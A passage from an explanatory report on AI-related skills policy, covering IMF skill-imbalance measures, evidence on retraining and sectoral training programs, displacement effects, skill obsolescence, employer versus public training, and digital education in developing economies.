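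The 23% is a share of graduates and the 9.5% is a share of ads, so comparing them can't establish that both countries have more skills than they need. The figures only show that the first country has higher demand and lower supply than the second. The index ranks countries against each other and doesn't count jobs that employers failed to fill. To confirm a shortage, economists would look for vacancies that stay open for a long time or pay that rises unusually fast.

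Sweden is one of the countries with high demand for new skills and too few trained workers. F&D's *picture this* (2026), an article in the IMF's magazine, lists Sweden and the Netherlands in this group, and Outsource Accelerator's *One in 10 jobs in rich nations now demands AI-era skills* adds Brazil and Mexico. Brazil's inclusion is surprising because only about one in twenty Brazilian ads asks for a new skill. Its demand is probably high only relative to its small supply of trained workers. Sweden and Brazil therefore get the same broad advice, although Brazil may first need better basic schooling.

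The note also includes a Skill Readiness Index, which measures how well a country could train people for new skills. It combines the share of recent graduates able to supply those skills, how often workers retrain, and adults' literacy and numeracy. A country with a high score can still have a shortage if employers demand more of these skills than its workers can supply.

Jaumotte and colleagues recommend that countries with a skills shortage provide more training for workers, teach IT in every field of study, strengthen science and technology education, and help people who want to move to regions with jobs. They recommend that countries with plenty of skills but little demand support innovation and make finance easier to access, so that firms use the skilled people already there.

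If a country has 100 openings that need a skill and 60 people who have it, training 20 more people can fill 20 more jobs. If another country has 60 openings and 100 skilled people, training 20 more leaves 120 people competing for 60 jobs. Some will emigrate, and others will take work that doesn't use what they learned. The second country needs more firms that want skilled workers.

It is less certain whether easier credit would produce such companies. The US companies that increasingly asked for new skills were more innovative and had better access to finance. But a company may borrow easily because it is innovative, in which case lending to less innovative companies wouldn't make them ask for new skills.

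The index covers all new skills, which is a bigger problem for anyone who applies this advice to AI. In the United States, places with more demand for new skills gained jobs, but places with more demand for AI skills did not. The note's evidence therefore supports training in new skills generally more than training in AI.

### What Georgieva said about education

The note is a discussion paper, and its conclusions aren't necessarily the IMF's official position. But Georgieva, the head of the IMF, has promoted its analysis. In *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work* (2026), she argued that finding or keeping a job will increasingly depend on being able to update one's skills.

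At the annual meetings in Bangkok on October 12, 2026, Georgieva described AI as a "slow-moving tsunami" that will affect education as well as labor markets and tax systems (Wee, 2026, *El FMI advirtió que la IA podría alterar el 40%*). Liu reports that she expects AI to change, improve or eliminate about 40% of jobs worldwide over time. She was particularly worried about young people. Fore (2026), in *IMF chief warns AI's 'slow-moving tsunami' is coming*, quotes her as saying that no young person wants a professional future as "a barista in a coffee shop".

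That worry is only partly about education. A graduate who serves coffee already has a degree but may not be able to find a job that uses it. By the logic of the January note, a country with many such graduates should focus more on helping firms grow than on producing more graduates, unless the graduates studied the wrong subjects.

### Whether retraining raises pay

The most relevant evaluation is *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025). They used records of 1.6 million training periods under the main US government program for jobseekers, from 2012 to 2023. They compared the earnings of people who trained with those of similar people who received only job-search help.

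Workers from exposed occupations earned considerably more after training, although their gains were 25% smaller than those of workers from less exposed occupations. This is encouraging for reskilling in general but less so for training in AI, because exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29% less than those who chose more general training.

Hyman and colleagues also estimated that 25% to 40% of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that people who leave them for more AI-intensive work tend to earn more. Because results vary a good deal around the average, a program could do better by steering people toward AI only when they come from occupations where the move has raised earnings.

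These estimates may be too high, because people who sign up for a course may be more ambitious than people who only want help with their job search, even if their past earnings are the same. Most of the trainees also had low incomes, so the results may not apply to a well-paid programmer who loses a job. Nearly all the trainees took their courses before employers began asking for ChatGPT skills.

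The gains came mostly from the last years of the data, when employers were short of workers. Hyman and colleagues suggest that firms give more weight to a certificate when they have to consider people they would normally pass over. If so, retraining will help exposed workers least when hiring is weak, which is when governments are most tempted to offer it.

Randomized trials give stronger evidence, though not about AI. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed US trials of programs that train low-wage workers for a particular industry. These programs choose applicants who seem likely to finish, teach them a trade and workplace habits, and use contacts with local employers to find them jobs. A lottery decided which suitable applicants were admitted, so those who weren't make a fair comparison group.

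Participants' earnings rose by about an eighth to a third, a large gain for job training, and the increase lasted. Most of it came from moving people into better-paid industries and occupations. Many participants would have found work without the program, but in worse jobs.

Governments can't assume that a large AI course would do as well. The people in the trials had passed a screening, and a program open to everyone would include many who would have failed it. The organizations also worked closely with employers, which is hard to do for millions of people. One of the most successful organizations, Per Scholas in New York, prepared people for entry-level IT support. AI can now do much of that work, so even a proven program may have to change what it teaches.

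To test AI training properly, researchers would have to offer places at random to some applicants and track every applicant's pay for several years. The experiments with job applications measured only invitations to interviews.

### Training when openings are scarce

Training doesn't create a vacancy for each person who finishes a course. If employers have already decided how many programmers to hire, a newly trained programmer who gets hired takes a job that someone else would have got. This would count as a success in an ordinary trial, which compares people who got training with people who didn't. The program would look even better if the person who lost out was in the comparison group.

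In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) measured this effect in France by studying job-search help for young, educated people who were out of work. In each of the experiment's 235 areas, 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the people in the study were offered help. This let the economists compare people who got no help in areas where many others did with people in areas where nobody did.

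Jobseekers who were offered help were more likely to find stable jobs at first. But part of this gain came from taking jobs that other jobseekers would otherwise have found, especially where the labor market was weak and those offered help competed mainly with other educated people. The gain later disappeared.

Job-search help is more likely than training to get some applicants jobs at the expense of others, because it doesn't teach new skills. A worker with a scarce skill can fill a job that would otherwise have stayed empty, and a firm that finds the staff it needs may expand, so it matters whether a country has a shortage. The French results are a reason for caution about AI courses in exposed occupations, where openings have become scarcer and many applicants are graduates.

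Suppose 1,000 people take a course and 100 more of them find work than would have without it. If 60 of those jobs would have gone to other people, the course added 40 jobs to the economy. A government that spent $2 million on the course paid $20,000 for each job the participants gained, but $50,000 for each job added.

A course that adds no jobs could still be worthwhile if it helps people who have been out of work for a long time, since they may lose their skills and contacts. But this is an argument about who should get the available jobs, and it supports programs for the long-term unemployed rather than for everyone in an exposed occupation.

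Training can also do more if people can afford to move for work. Jaumotte and colleagues therefore recommend affordable housing. A clerk who retrains in a declining town gains little if the new jobs are in a city where rent would take most of the extra pay.

### Skills that go out of date

A course takes time to design, approve and teach, and AI products change in the meantime. A two-year program planned in 2024 around writing prompts for a chatbot would have produced its first graduates when employers were asking for people who can manage agents. The skill of writing precise instructions may also lose value as AI gets better at understanding vague ones.

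In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) used job ads to study how quickly skills become outdated in technical work. They found that graduates in technology-intensive subjects such as computer science and engineering start with a large pay advantage over other graduates, but it shrinks rapidly as they gain experience. The skills employers want change faster in these careers, so what people learned in college loses value sooner. Many of these graduates later move to occupations that change more slowly.

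How fast a skill loses value can decide whether a course is worth taking. If a fixed share of the extra pay survives from each year to the next, then:

total extra pay = extra pay in the first year ÷ (1 − share that survives each year)

A course might cost $4,000, including lost wages, and raise pay by $1,500 in the first year. If 80% of the gain carries over from each year to the next, the gains total $7,500 and the course is a good investment. If only half carries over, they total $3,000 and the worker would have been better off staying at work.

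Speed matters less for a one-week course that an office can repeat every year. For longer programs, it makes sense to teach skills and knowledge that stay useful, such as statistics, clear writing and enough knowledge of a subject to notice when an AI system is wrong. The January note's recommendation to teach IT in all fields of study fits this approach. For example, a nurse who understands how patient data are organized can learn a new program when the hospital changes suppliers.

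The stable rankings of in-demand skills on Upwork suggest that the skills clients want change more slowly than AI products. But when American employers start asking for a new skill, British employers typically follow within four months. A company can arrange a workshop in that time, but revising a university degree takes longer.

### Whether employers should do the training

Employers know which tools they use and can train people who already have a job, so nobody has to guess whether there will be an opening. Their advantage is greatest in teaching people to combine AI with a company's own data, one of the three kinds of AI skill Kirti described. 林 suggests that companies build training around the data a job uses, what AI produces from that data and who checks the result. A public college can't teach much of that because it doesn't have the data.

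Employers have less reason to teach skills that are useful everywhere than skills that are useful only in their own company. Suppose a company spends $2,000 to teach an accountant to work with AI, and the accountant then produces $3,000 more a year. If other companies can use the skill, one of them may offer the accountant most of that $3,000 as higher pay. The first company then has to match the offer or lose the accountant, and either way it may not recover its $2,000. It doesn't run this risk with a skill that is useful only inside the company. Economists have made this argument since Gary Becker's work on human capital in the 1960s, and it suggests that public money should go to general AI literacy, while companies pay to connect AI to their own systems.

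Jaumotte and colleagues want governments to limit non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a rival. This would help skills spread as trained workers move between firms. But employers would also be more cautious about paying for general training, so a government that restricts these agreements has more reason to fund training itself.

*Tackling Youth Unemployment* (Alfonsi, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches in an experiment with about 1,700 young workers and 1,500 firms in Uganda. Some workers were offered six months of vocational training before they looked for work. Others were matched with firms that received a subsidy to hire and train them for six months.

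Young people trained by firms and those given vocational training both learned skills and worked more than those offered neither. The firm-trained group benefited sooner, but its advantage faded and the vocational group ended up ahead, apparently because its members had a certificate to show the next employer. When they lost a job, they got offers faster.

The skills were in trades such as hairdressing, welding and motor repair, and few economies resemble Uganda's. But an office worker who learned to use AI at one company has the same difficulty proving it to another. A recognized test could help, and it would cost a government much less than running courses. The test would have to be hard enough that passing it shows skill, so a certificate for watching a few videos would not be enough.

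Many firms also have little to teach yet, such as the French companies still experimenting with generative AI. Small firms in particular may need outside help before they can train anyone.

### AI requirements as a filter

Employers may ask for AI skills that a job doesn't need because they have too many applicants. There is a precedent in the degree and experience requirements in US job ads. *Downskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, 2016) studied 82.5 million postings from 2010 to 2014, as the country recovered from the financial crisis. When local unemployment fell by one percentage point, the share of ads that required a bachelor's degree fell by about 0.27 percentage points. Employers had been demanding degrees partly because applicants were plentiful.

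The same behavior could produce both of the IMF's headline results. When companies cut hiring in exposed occupations, more people apply for each remaining job, and recruiters can easily narrow the pool by asking for AI skills. If this explanation is right, AI requirements should have risen most where applicants per opening rose most, and they should become rarer when hiring recovers. Economists could check the first prediction now by combining job ads with data on applications.

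Filtering probably does not explain the whole increase. PwC found that the AI share of ads rose in every sector it analyzed, and many companies have bought AI tools that they want somebody to use. But filtering could explain some of it, particularly in ads that mention AI without describing a task that uses it.

If employers use an AI skills requirement only to filter applicants, a course can still help the person who takes it. Suppose ten people apply for a job and each has a 10% chance. If two of them take an AI course and the employer considers only those two, each of them has a 50% chance. If all ten take it, each has a 10% chance again, and they have all paid for the course. A government that subsidized the course for all ten would have spent money without helping any of them, unless the course also made them better at the job.

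The résumé experiment by Firpo and colleagues suggests that British employers weren't using AI qualifications as a strict filter in 2021, though they may be now. A government can protect itself by paying for courses that measurably improve people's work, not just those that appear most often in job ads.

### Digital education in poorer economies

In the IMF working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) used data on how people use AI to estimate that the time it saves is worth about $2.7 trillion, or 3.4% of GDP. In developing economies, however, AI use has hardly spread beyond a small group of professionals.

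Digital education would help people who don't use AI because they don't know how. It would help much less for people who have no reliable internet connection or whose work gives them little to use AI for. Fan and Nguyen don't establish which of these obstacles matters most, but they identify language as another, finding that countries where English isn't an official language have more difficulty adopting AI.

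Some of that difference may have other causes. English is an official language in India and the Philippines, which have large outsourcing industries that serve American and British companies. Workers there might use AI more because of those clients, even if chatbots were equally good in every language. If language is the problem, governments could teach more English, or developers could make tools that work well in more languages. Better tools would help an adult who left school at 12 much sooner than English lessons would.

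Access to digital infrastructure is also a problem. *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a paper for the ILO and the World Bank, examines exposure to generative AI in 135 countries with about two thirds of the world's employment. According to the ILO, disruption may reach developing economies faster than productivity gains do, because of gaps in digital infrastructure and differences in the tasks people do. For example, a call center already has computers and a fast connection, so its owner can automate calls right away, but a rural teacher who could use AI to prepare lessons may have neither.

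A trial in Nigeria shows that digital education can work in a poorer country when the equipment is available. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested a six-week after-school program in which secondary school students practiced English with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, guided by teachers. Students randomly assigned a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile.

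That is a large effect for six weeks. But English is Nigeria's official language, so the students did not face the obstacle that Fan and Nguyen describe. The trial measured test scores, not later employment. A student who has learned to use a chatbot may still find few local employers who want that skill.

At the annual meetings, the World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, promoted another approach, "Small AI", meaning cheap tools for specific tasks that run on basic devices and in local languages. Liu reports Banga's example of an Indian farmer who can't read but identifies a crop disease by pointing a simple phone at a leaf. Thailand's finance minister, Ekniti Nitithanprapas, described an assistant that helps nearly a million small merchants manage stock and work out profits. The assistant is part of a payment app they already use, so they have little new to learn.

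*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya, some of whom were given an AI adviser on WhatsApp. On average, the adviser made no difference to revenue and profits. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained, while those who had been struggling did worse than similar owners without the adviser. Even when an AI tool is easy to use, teaching people how to judge and apply its advice may therefore matter more than teaching them how to operate it.

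Few job ads in Brazil and South Africa mention AI skills, and in countries with less formal employment, the share of workers who could use such skills to get an advertised job is probably even smaller. Digital education there may do more for self-employed people, for example by helping a farmer save a crop or a shopkeeper keep rice in stock, and a study of job postings would miss those benefits.
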